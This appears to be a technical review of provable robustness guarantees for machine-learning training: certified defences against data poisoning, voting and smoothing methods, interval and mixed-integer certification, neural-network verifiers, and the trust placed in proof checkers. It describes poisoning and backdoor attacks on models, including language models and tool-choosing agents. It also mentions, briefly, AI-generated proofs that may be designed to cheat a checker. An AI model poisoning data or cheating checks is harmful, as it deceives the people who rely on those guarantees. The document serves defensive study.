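# Provable guarantees for robust training, and whether theorem provers can verify the systems that check them

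## What would it mean to prove that training is robust?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure is an algorithm that sets the parameters so that the function fits a dataset. People call a model or its training robust if the model still behaves well after some change in the training data, in the inputs it later receives, or in the circumstances of its use. Researchers usually test for robustness by making a change and measuring the effect. Researchers in a smaller field, which draws on the formal verification of hardware and software, look for mathematical proofs that a stated property holds under every change of a stated kind. Such proofs are long and easy to get wrong, so these researchers rely on computer programs to find and check them, and those programs can also have errors.

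One reason to want proof is that developers train on datasets too large for anyone to inspect. An attacker who slips examples into them can steer the resulting model, an attack called data poisoning. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes an arms race in which each defence stops the attacks its designers knew about and new attacks then get around it. A proof that covered all attacks of a given size would end the race for attacks of that size.

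### The general form of the claim

Let D be the dataset, s the random seed and θ the parameters that training returns. The seed settles every random choice, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order in which the procedure reads the examples. With s held fixed, training is an ordinary function:

A(D, s) = θ

Robustness of training then takes this form:

for every D′ in T(D), property P holds of A(D′, s)

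Here T(D) is the set of allowed datasets around D, and P can be any property of the finished model, such as classifying a particular medical scan correctly. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in nearly these terms. It builds T(D) by altering up to n examples within fixed limits, removing up to n, or replacing up to n with others.

Whoever makes the claim chooses T(D) and P, and a poor choice makes the guarantee of little use. If T(D) contains only datasets with one altered label, the proof does not cover datasets with two. If P requires only that the model's answers do not change, a model that always gives the same answer will pass. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the starting parameters, data order and training settings stay the same whether or not someone has tampered with the data. Their guarantee therefore covers a single seed, and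 a developer who retrains with another one needs a new proof. A stronger claim would hold for every seed s, or for all but a small fraction of seeds.

### Four claims that share a name

The formula as it stands expresses resistance to corrupted training data. Changing the dataset can change the trained parameters, so a proof must cover every model that training could have produced.

Resistance to altered inputs is a property of one trained network, with its parameters θ fixed. It means that for every x′ within distance r of x, the network gives x′ the same label as x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, distinguishes attackers who act during training from those who act afterwards, and warns that a defence against one need not work against the other. Suppose an attacker plants training pictures of stop signs that carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed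 limit". The trained network may label every clean stop sign correctly, even when the pixels change slightly, but misread every sign with a sticker, because a sticker is a larger change than r allows. A guarantee against this kind of backdoor has to limit changes to both the training data and the test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker may add or delete and how far the attacker may alter the test image.

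Good performance on new data from the same source is a statistical claim, with no attacker in it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a guarantee of this sort for billion-parameter language models that learn from problems a program can mark, such as mathematics and coding exercises. If marks run from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − p:

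average mark on new problems ≥ average mark on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/p)) / 2m]

In this bound, m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and C is the compressed size, in bits, of the change that fine-tuning made to the model. The bound is useful only when C is small. With 10,000 problems, p = 0.05 and a large n, a change that compresses to 100 bits lowers the guaranteed average mark by about 6 percentage points. A change of a million bits lowers it by nearly 600, so the bound guarantees only that the average mark exceeds some negative number. Zhu and colleagues therefore compressed the change severely, and their bounds came within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured. The probability is over the random draw of training problems. The guarantee applies to the average mark, not to any particular problem, and it requires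 the old and new problems to come independently from one distribution, a condition that an attacker breaks by planting examples.

There is no agreed formula for behaving as intended in new situations. Writing one would require defining the set of situations and the property "as intended". *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a common type of safety test, in which a language model answers questions about hypothetical scenarios, assumes that one can infer the model's behaviour across the relevant real-world situations. The paper calls this assumption situation-generalization.

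Experiments suggest that good behaviour sometimes carries over beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained one of Anthropic's Claude models on about 10,000 examples that resembled a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%, but examples with better-reasoned answers brought it down to about 3%. Training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, did as well on the test and better on an audit. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports wide gains from rewarding beneficial traits, even when the training covered one domain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that extra training on documents about well-behaved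 or badly behaved AI made little difference to one model in realistic chat and agent tests. All of these results are measurements on chosen cases, and nobody has turned them into a guarantee that covers every case.

Improving one kind of robustness can also weaken another. According to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), adversarial training, which hardens a network by training it on altered inputs, makes the network worse at handling data whose mix of cases differs from that of the training set.

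### Proofs, tests and certificates

A test that finds no failure is weaker than a proof. If an attacker can flip up to five labels in a set of 100 training examples with yes-or-no labels, there are 79,375,496 possible datasets, including the original. A tester who retrains on a million of them, picked at random, and sees no failure can be 95% confident that datasets that cause a failure make up less than about three in a million. More than 200 such datasets could still exist, and the attacker needs only one. If the attacker can also change the numbers inside each example by any small amount, the set of possible datasets is infinite, and a tester can't retrain on them all. A proof can cover every dataset in either case by reasoning about the set as a whole.

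A certificate lets someone else confirm a claim without repeating the search behind it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can quickly multiply them to check, even though finding them takes some effort. For training, a certificate could naturally include a reachable parameter set, a region that contains A(D′, s) for every allowed D′. In the 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues use a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. If P holds everywhere in the box, then P holds for every model that training could produce. The certificate must also let a checker confirm that no allowed dataset leads outside the box.

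A verifier, the program that decides such claims, is sound if whatever it accepts is true. It is complete if it can settle every case within its scope, and so confirms a property whenever the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that rejects everything is sound. The box usually contains parameter values that no allowed dataset produces, and if one of these violates P, the verifier cannot certify the model, even though the model may be robust. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and its failure to certify a model is not evidence that the model is vulnerable. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) achieved both soundness and completeness by encoding all of training exactly, but this took so much computation that the experiments were limited to linear models with 80 to 320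 training examples.

### Untrusted search and a small kernel

Proof assistants, programs in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language, also separate finding a proof from checking it. In Lean, a widely used one, a proof is an expression, called a proof term, that spells out every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026) give a small example in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes. A one-bit message is encrypted with a one-bit key, and the result is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. The theorem is that encrypting twice with the same key returns the original message. A one-line script has Lean compute the result for each of the four combinations of message and key. The script builds the proof term, and the kernel, the part of Lean that determines whether a proof is accepted, checks that the term proves the theorem.

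A correct kernel rejects a wrong proof term, whether a mathematician wrote it or a language model guessed it after a thousand failures. Trusting the proof therefore mainly requires trusting the kernel. Lean's kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, which is small enough for other programmers to write independent versions and compare the results. This is a useful precaution because kernels have had bugs.

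The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a checked proof to be trustworthy: the kernel, the compiler that translated it, the operating system and the hardware. Users sometimes enlarge it to make checking faster. For example, Lean can run a calculation as compiled code instead of working through it in the kernel. Freer and Subramanian say this is up to 10,000 times faster, but the proof then also depends on Lean's own compiler.

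The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest is for proofs that may be designed to cheat, which the manual says include unreviewed AI-generated proofs. After that check, the user still relies on the logic, the kernel, the checking tool, the sandbox that isolates the suspect code, and the person who wrote the theorem statement.

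### Five things that must all be right

Before a proof about training protects anyone, five things have to hold together.

- *The specification* has to capture what people want. T(D) must include the changes that may really happen, and P must rule out the harm they fear. A guarantee that assumes a fixed data order, for example, does not cover an attacker who can reorder the data.
- *The theorem* has to be true: the algorithm, as someone has described it on paper, must meet the specification.
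- *The code* has to carry out that algorithm. Amazon's Cedar, a language for access permissions, has a 1,700-line model in Lean, about which its developers prove theorems, and a production program of 15,700 lines in Rust. The Lean work exposed four bugs that testing had missed. The developers still run 100 million tests a night to compare the two versions, because the theorems are about the model.
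- *The run* that produced θ has to have used that code, with the stated data and seed. Cryptographers can supply evidence of this with zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a computation without revealing its data. As Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, point out, such evidence shows that the computation matched the described algorithm, and leaves open whether the guarantee claimed for the algorithm is valid.
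- *The checker* has to accept only valid proofs, which brings in the whole trusted computing base.

A case from 2022 involves a sound theorem and a faulty program. The guarantee in question was differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the result. In the notation above, for every D′ that differs from D in one example, and for every set S of possible parameters,

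Pr[A(D, s) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′, s) ∈ S] + δ

where the probability is over the random seed, δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Training procedures achieve this by clipping, which caps the influence of each example, and then adding random noise in proportion to the cap.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined a published system whose developers claimed ε = 0.21. If that were correct, and leaving δ aside, anyone guessing whether a particular example was in the training data would have a hit rate at most 1.23 times their false-alarm rate. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same images plus one mislabelled one. They then used each model's error on the mislabelled image to guess whether the model had trained on it. They got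 4,922 hits and 174 false alarms, a ratio of 28. Even after a generous allowance for chance, this meant ε had to be above 2.79.

The mistake was in the code. The program averaged over batches of 4,096 examples, which divided each example's contribution by 4,096, and then clipped the result. It divided by 4,096 again when calculating how much noise to add, so the noise was too small by that factor. The theory called for the larger amount, and the developers began correcting the program to match. A machine-checked proof of the theorem would not have caught the error, because the program did not carry out the algorithm the theorem described. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that a test with 1,000 models, taking about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

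Mistakes of this kind are still common. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that undermined the theoretical guarantees. Some specialised programming languages can verify the privacy property of the program itself, so the theorem applies to the actual code. Few developers use them, because they are hard to learn and to fit into existing data pipelines.

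## Can it be proved that corrupted data will not change the result?

This can be proved for a limited amount of corruption, usually for one prediction at a time. Researchers have three main methods. They can split the data among many models and have the models vote, so that each corrupted example affects only one model. They can add random noise, so that a few changed examples barely change the probability of any result. Or they can train a model as usual and calculate how far corruption could shift its parameters.

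Developers rarely have a clean dataset to compare with, so they start with a dataset D that may already be poisoned and prove that every dataset within k changes of D leads to the same prediction. If the attacker made at most k changes, the clean dataset is one of these and would have led to that prediction too. The proof doesn't require knowing which examples are poisoned. The prediction may still be wrong, because a model trained on clean data can also make mistakes.

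### Voting among separate models

Levine and Feizi popularised the voting defence in 2020 under the name Deep Partition Aggregation. The developer divides the training data into S separate parts, called shards, by a fixed rule, trains one model on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. Suppose the leading answer gets V₁ votes and the runner-up gets V₂. Adding or deleting one example changes one shard, and the proof assumes the worst, that the attacker now controls that shard's model completely. The most damaging thing the attacker can do with it is to move its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After k corrupted examples the gap is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k, so the leader stays ahead if

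V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

A vote of 400 to 60 has a gap of 340 and tolerates 169 corrupted examples. Replacing an example counts as a deletion and an addition, so it may use up two of the 169. With S shards, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most (S − 1)/2 corrupted examples, so a strong guarantee needs many shards.

The argument requires only that an untouched shard gives the same model as before, which a developer can ensure by fixing the random seeds, so it works for any kind of model, however large. But each model trains on only a small part of the data, and every prediction requires running all the models. For the MNIST digits, one version of the defence uses 3,000 models, which leaves 20 labelled images for each.

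### Votes on generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences all the later ones. The models therefore vote on the first token, all receive the winner, then vote on the second, and so on. If k corrupted examples are too few to overturn even the closest of the first L votes, the first L tokens cannot change. The first token stays the same, so every untouched model receives the same text when it votes on the second, and the same reasoning applies to each later token up to L.

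They certify two properties. Stability means that no token changes, which is often stricter than necessary because most changes of wording are harmless. Validity means that the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output. The attack that needs the fewest votes repeatedly takes one from whichever answer is in the lead and gives it to the harmful one, and their algorithm counts these votes. Suppose 20 models split 12 to 8 between two harmless tokens. Two corrupted examples could tie the vote, so stability tolerates only one. A harmful token that starts with no votes needs at least seven to tie for the lead.

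Their largest experiment concerned AI agents that choose which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters, 100 examples each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. This is close to the maximum possible when 500 copies vote. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training, so many of the protected choices are wrong. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. When they retrained only the last three layers of each copy, answers came about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of examples an attacker would have to corrupt fell to 163.

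The guarantees were weaker for preference tuning, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Ghitu and Wicker tested three models of one to four billion parameters and used 20 shards, so no certificate could cover more than nine corrupted examples. Against one corrupted example, the basic vote certified that the first token would not change for 86–95% of prompts, depending on the model. Against nine, this fell to 10–46%, and the certified text averaged less than one token. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised the range for nine examples to 42–62%.

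The validity guarantee lasted longer. With one corrupted example, the system could not be made to produce more than about 20 to 25 tokens of a specified harmful reply, and with nine, about eight or nine tokens. However, each certificate covers only one exact wording, so a paraphrase of the same harmful advice needs its own certificate.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried a published attack that poisons 10% of the preference data, far more than their certificates cover. In the worst case, it succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% against the 20 voters. This is encouraging, but it is a measurement of one attack and doesn't guarantee protection against others.

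The guarantee does not cover several important threats. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data would reach every voter. The certificates apply only to the prompt as given, and Ghitu and Wicker list prompt-based attacks, altered inputs and backdoors with triggers as open problems.

### Adding noise

In randomised smoothing over training sets, the developer trains a model on each of many noisy copies of the data and returns the most common prediction. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and the noise flips each one with probability q, where q is less than ½. Suppose also that, for some input, a model trained on a noisy copy answers "yes" with probability p.

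Now an attacker flips k labels before the noise is added. For any particular set of noisy labels, each flip changes the probability of drawing that set by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q. The answer "no" had probability 1 − p, so "yes" remains the more likely answer as long as

((1 − q)/q)ᵏ · (1 − p) < ½

When p = 0.99, this holds for up to nine flipped labels if q = 0.4, but for only one if q = 0.1. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to more corruption, but it also makes the labels less accurate, so a p of 0.99 is harder to reach. Developers usually have to estimate p by retraining many times, in which case the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The smoothing method that Sosnin and colleagues compare their work with applies only to linear models and flipped labels.

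Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee, with the noise usually inside the training procedure. Its definition, given in the previous section, compares two datasets that differ in one example. To cover k changes, one can apply it k times along a chain of datasets, each of which differs from the last in one example. Suppose training on D produces a model that violates the property P with probability f. For any D′ that is k changes away,

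Pr[A(D′, s) violates P] ≤ e^(kε) · f + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

If f = 0.1%, ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, the limit is 1.2% for five changed examples and about 15% for ten. For 14, it exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

This version of the guarantee is statistical. It covers all seeds together, whereas a reachable parameter set covers one seed with certainty. A developer who trains once may therefore still get one of the bad models. The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot control the noise and that the developer has a trustworthy value for f, which differential privacy does not supply.

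### Carrying bounds through every training step

Abstract Gradient Training, the method in the 2024 and 2025 papers by Sosnin and colleagues, can analyse an ordinary training procedure without splitting the data or adding noise. Training normally repeats the step

θ ← θ − αΔ

where α is the step size and Δ is the average gradient over a batch of b examples. The gradient describes how the error on an example changes as each parameter changes. Abstract Gradient Training replaces θ with a box, whose lower and upper limits are θ_L and θ_U. The box starts as a single point, because the starting parameters are known, and each training step then changes it as follows.

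1. For every example in the batch, the program bounds the gradient over all parameters in the box. This accounts for corruption in earlier batches. It then bounds the gradient again, this time also letting the example itself change as far as the attacker could change it.
2. To find the largest possible average gradient, Δ_U, it adds up the upper bounds for unaltered examples, adds the n largest increases that altering an example could cause, and divides by b. It finds the smallest, Δ_L, in the same way.
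3. It updates the box:

θ_L ← θ_L − αΔ_U
θ_U ← θ_U − αΔ_L

The proof of soundness is a short induction on the training steps. If the box contains every reachable parameter value before a step, subtracting the largest possible update from the lower limit and the smallest from the upper limit gives a box that contains every reachable value after it. When training ends, the program checks the prediction for all parameter values in the box, using methods developed for analyzing trained networks.

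Step 2 needs a limit on how much one example can matter. An attacker who can insert anything could choose an example with a gradient of a billion, and no finite box could allow for every such choice. For attackers of this kind, training has to clip, which means replacing any component of an example's gradient above a threshold κ with κ, and any below −κ with −κ. Then n inserted examples can add at most nκ to the sum, and

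Δ_U = (1/b) · (sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ)

The guarantee applies only to a procedure that clips in this way. Private training usually limits the overall length of each gradient instead.

The method also overestimates the attacker's power in two other ways. It picks the n most harmful examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose one set for all parameters. It also lets the attacker corrupt n examples in every batch, even when the claim is about n examples in the whole dataset.

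### Why loose bounds compound

A model with one parameter w shows what can go wrong. Let the loss be ½(w − x)², so that the gradient is w − x, and let the step size be 0.1. If x is the batch mean, each step is

w ← w − 0.1(w − x) = 0.9w + 0.1x

Suppose the attacker can move x anywhere within an interval of width 0.2 at every step. If the possible values of w span a width W before a step, they span 0.9W + 0.02 after it. Starting from zero, the width after t steps is

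W = 0.2 · (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

which is 0.199 after 50 steps and never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can reach both ends of this range by holding x at its highest or lowest value throughout.

Naive interval arithmetic first works out the range of the gradient w − x, which has width W + 0.2. It then subtracts 0.1 times this range from the range of w. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the new width is W + 0.1(W + 0.2) = 1.1W + 0.02, and after t steps

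W = 0.2 · (1.1ᵗ − 1)

| Steps | True width | Naive width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.319 |
| 50 | 0.199 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 2,756 |

The error arises because w appears twice in the update. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as separate quantities, so it allows w to be at the top of its range in one place and at the bottom in the other. Real training multiplies any difference in w by 0.9 at each step, but the naive calculation multiplies it by 1.1. Each step starts from the previous step's overly wide interval, so the excess grows exponentially.

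Smaller steps do not help, because training then needs more of them. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the starting value of w, the naive growth factor is roughly 100 for any small step size. The bounds are therefore worst for a model trained long enough to converge.

An easy remedy in this example is to rewrite the update as 0.9w + 0.1x before applying interval arithmetic. In a neural network, the gradient depends on many parameters, and there is usually no such simple form. Abstract Gradient Training with boxes subtracts one interval from another, as in the original update. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) points out that these intervals can only grow, even if training is converging.

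Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points from Half-Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The attacker could flip one label. Interval arithmetic took about two seconds and gave a box whose widths added up to 340. Solving each step exactly, but drawing a new box after every step, reduced the total to 199 and took about five minutes. Solving all 14 steps as one problem reduced it to 15 and took 54 minutes. They also retrained the classifier with every possible flip and found that each limit of the last box was reached by some flip. Most of the excess width in the second box therefore came from drawing a new box after each step, which discards information about which parameter values can occur together.

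### What the box method has certified

Interval bounds are still useful if training is short and the batches are large. The n corrupted examples make up a smaller share of a larger batch, and in a shorter run the error grows over fewer steps. The experiments on Abstract Gradient Training use short runs and large batches.

Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on the largest dataset, about two million readings of household electricity use, in a single pass with 10,000 readings per batch. They obtained a meaningful limit on the network's prediction error even when the attacker could slightly alter every reading. Wider and deeper networks had looser limits.

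Sosnin and colleagues tested Abstract Gradient Training on MNIST against an attacker who could flip labels. They reduced each image to 32 numbers and made only three updates, each using all 60,000 images. Abstract Gradient Training certified more predictions than randomised smoothing when there were few flips, but voting did better at every number of flips they tried. However, they estimated that Abstract Gradient Training took only a few seconds, while training the 3,000 voting models took about 20 hours.

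For larger networks, they retrained only the final layers and left the other parameters fixed, which limits what the attacker can affect. One experiment used a small image network that distinguishes normal from abnormal retinal scans. The network had already learned from two of three kinds of disease, and the possibly poisoned data came from the third. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of the new ones. If the attacker could alter the images instead, changing about 500 per batch by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel cancelled the benefit. Backdoors were harder still to guard against, and even with clean training data, allowing a change of 0.009 per pixel in the test image brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%.

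Another experiment retrained the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles from a car's camera. The limits on error again loosened as the number of possibly corrupted labels grew, and they were very sensitive to how much each label could change.

According to Sosnin and colleagues, the calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but in their own timings for the retinal scans it took nearly ten times as long.

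The same boxes can make differentially private predictions more accurate. A system that releases private predictions adds noise in proportion to how much a few changed examples could alter the answer. Without further information, the noise must be scaled to the largest possible change, which is 1 for a yes-or-no answer. A certificate that the answer would stay the same if 15 examples were replaced reduces that figure to less than 0.01 when ε = 2. In three tests, including one on film reviews, this preserved nearly all the accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than before.

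### Solving each step exactly

Lorenz and colleagues avoid the error in the worked example by treating each training step as an optimisation problem. Their method, MIBP-Cert, finds the smallest and largest values each parameter could have after the step, given that the old parameters lie in the current box, the data is within the attacker's reach, and all the equations linking them hold. Some of the unknowns are whole numbers that record whether each unit in the network is on or off, so the method is a form of mixed-integer programming. In the one-parameter example, it would give the correct width of 0.199.

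They compared it with FullCert, their earlier interval-based method, on small networks. The attacker could change every feature of every training example by up to a fixed amount. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly under any such attack.

| Dataset | Allowed change per feature | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
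| Half-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris flowers, two species | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris flowers, two species | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris flowers, three species | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

The extra precision makes little difference when the allowed change is tiny, and matters more as it grows.

MIBP-Cert can also cover errors that no attacker caused. Lorenz and colleagues applied it to a health survey with 714 responses from people over 50, some of whom had not answered the questions on mental health. The certificates showed that 98.6% of the model's predictions on test cases would have stayed the same whatever the missing answers might have been. If people might instead have rated their mental health one grade too high, 91.5% would have stayed the same. The model was right only 56% of the time,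 so these certificates establish little beyond the stability of its predictions.

The method has to solve two optimisation problems per parameter at every step, and these get much harder as the amount of corruption increases. With batches of 100 examples, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps when the allowed change was 0.01, and 174,552 when it was 0.1.

### Solving all of training exactly

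MIBP-Cert still computes a box after each step. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed the boxes by putting the attack, every training step and the final test into a single mixed-integer problem. Like the box methods, theirs fixes the starting parameters, data order and training settings, so its result is exact for one random seed. Each poisoned example replaces the original in its batch.

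The solver computes lower and upper bounds on the worst possible harm. Any poisoned dataset it finds is a working attack, so the worst possible harm is at least as great as the harm that dataset causes. The solver also proves upper limits on the harm any attack could do, and each limit is a valid certificate. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has found both the most harmful attack and the strongest true guarantee.

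Sosnin and colleagues used linear models and gave the solver an hour and eight processor threads for each problem. On Half-Moons, with 100 training points, the solver finished for up to five flipped labels, the case described in the previous section with 79,375,496 possible datasets. With six or more flips, it ran out of time and returned a limit that was sound but possibly too pessimistic. The older methods certified an accuracy of 0% in these experiments because the datasets were too small to dilute the corruption.

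The solver found the most disruptive way to alter 50 of the outcomes in records from 320 diabetes patients by up to 0.5 each. The altered data made the training error swing up and down instead of settling. Such attacks can help researchers tell how much of a loose certificate reflects real danger and how much comes from the method of calculation.

Some of the computing time is probably unavoidable. Lorenz and colleagues cite a proof that computing exact limits for a trained network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Faster solvers may extend the exact method to somewhat larger models, but in the worst case the computing time will probably grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

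## Can training produce a network whose robustness can be proved?

Training can produce small image classifiers that are provably robust to slight changes in the image, although the proofs cover only some images and the network loses accuracy. The guarantees in this section concern altered inputs, not corrupted training data. Developers can make the proofs easier to find by training the network with the verifier in mind.

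### What the verifier has to show

A classifier gives every possible label a score and returns the label with the highest score. Let x be an image with correct label y, and let f_y and f_i be the scores for y and for some other label i. The network is robust at x within distance r if

f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0, for every other label i and every x′ within r of x

For images, r usually limits how much each pixel value can change, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 lets every value move up or down by up to two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, a change that is hard to see.

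In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) call this a local property because it concerns the neighbourhood of one example. A global property, such as one covering every position and speed of two aircraft within stated ranges, is not tied to an example. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to write down for images because a single pixel has no fixed meaning.

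### Intervals, lines and cases

Most verifiers work through the network layer by layer. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative sums with 0, an operation called relu. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and can vary by h on either side, the weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and can vary by |W|h on either side, where W contains the layer's weights, b contains its biases, and |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Since relu never decreases, applying it to both limits gives the limits on the next layer's inputs.

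A very small network shows where this goes wrong:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the interval calculation puts y between −1 and 2. But y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The calculation allows the first term to be 0 while the second is 1, but no value of x makes both true. The interval calculation for the training step in the previous section had the same flaw.

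Linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If z can lie anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

λz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1

In the example x is never negative, so relu(x) is just x. For the second term, z = x − 1 runs from −1 to 1 and the upper line is x/2. Therefore

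x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − λ(x − 1)

The left side is never below 0, and the right side is never above 2 − λ. With λ = 0 the bounds are 0 and 2, and with λ = 1 they are 0 and 1, which are exact. Because the choice of slope affects the bounds, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes throughout a network to get the best bound it can.

But even the best slopes leave gaps. At x = 1, the lower line gives ½, while y is actually 1. In a deep network, gaps like this accumulate from layer to layer.

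Branch-and-bound closes the gaps by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, the second ReLU switches on at x = 1. For x between 0 and 1 it is off, so y = x, which runs from 0 to 1. For x between 1 and 2 it is on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together the two cases give the true range, 0 to 1. The second case depends on cancelling x, because bounding the two terms separately with plain intervals would still put y between 0 and 2.

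In a larger network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Bound the margin f_y − f_i over the whole region. If the lower bound is above zero, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, pick an undecided ReLU, meaning one whose input could be positive or negative, and create one case where it is on and one where it is off.
3. Bound each case again with this extra information. Discard the cases where the bound is now good enough and split the others further.
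4. Search for a counterexample as well, and stop if one turns up.

With k undecided ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30. Good bounds settle most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so probably no method is fast in every case. Rounding errors and bugs aside, branch-and-bound is complete given enough time. In practice it runs under a time limit and leaves some questions unresolved.

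### What the best verifiers can settle

Developers of these programs compete every year on a common set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second, settling 3,108 problems. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third, settling 2,679.

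One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic program that looked for counterexamples and then tried linear relaxation, without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner, but only 544 proofs. Running without a graphics processor may account for some of that difference. Still, the results suggest that simple attacks find most of the failures in these problems, and that more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs.

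The competition also shows how much faster verification has become. One set of problems concerns 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. In the first attempt to verify these networks, published in 2017, some problems took days and some never finished. Competitors now get 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but it appears in only 18 problems, and in some of these only one pixel can change. Other networks in the competition have nearly 70 million parameters but only two or five inputs that vary. A verifier can split such a small input space into pieces, which it cannot do with the thousands of pixel values in a photograph.

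### Putting the bound into the loss

Training normally lowers a loss L, a number that is large when the network favours a wrong label. To make a network robust, a developer would like to lower the worst loss that any allowed change to the input can cause, averaged over the training examples:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within r of x of L(f(x′), y) ]

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it for every example at every step. There are two cheap substitutes, one on each side of the true value:

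L_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_ver

Adversarial training minimises L_adv, the loss on the most harmful x′ that a quick attack finds. L_ver comes from interval bounds, and is the loss the network would have if the correct label had its lowest possible margin over every other label at once. Certified training includes L_ver in the loss, so that training adjusts the parameters to improve the verifier's bound.

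Using L_ver alone makes networks easy to verify but inaccurate. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare several compromises. One of the most successful, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

L = (1 − μ) · L_adv + μ · L_ver

where μ is between 0 and 1. This average can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is not a valid bound. That does not matter, because the loss only steers the training and the proof comes afterwards.

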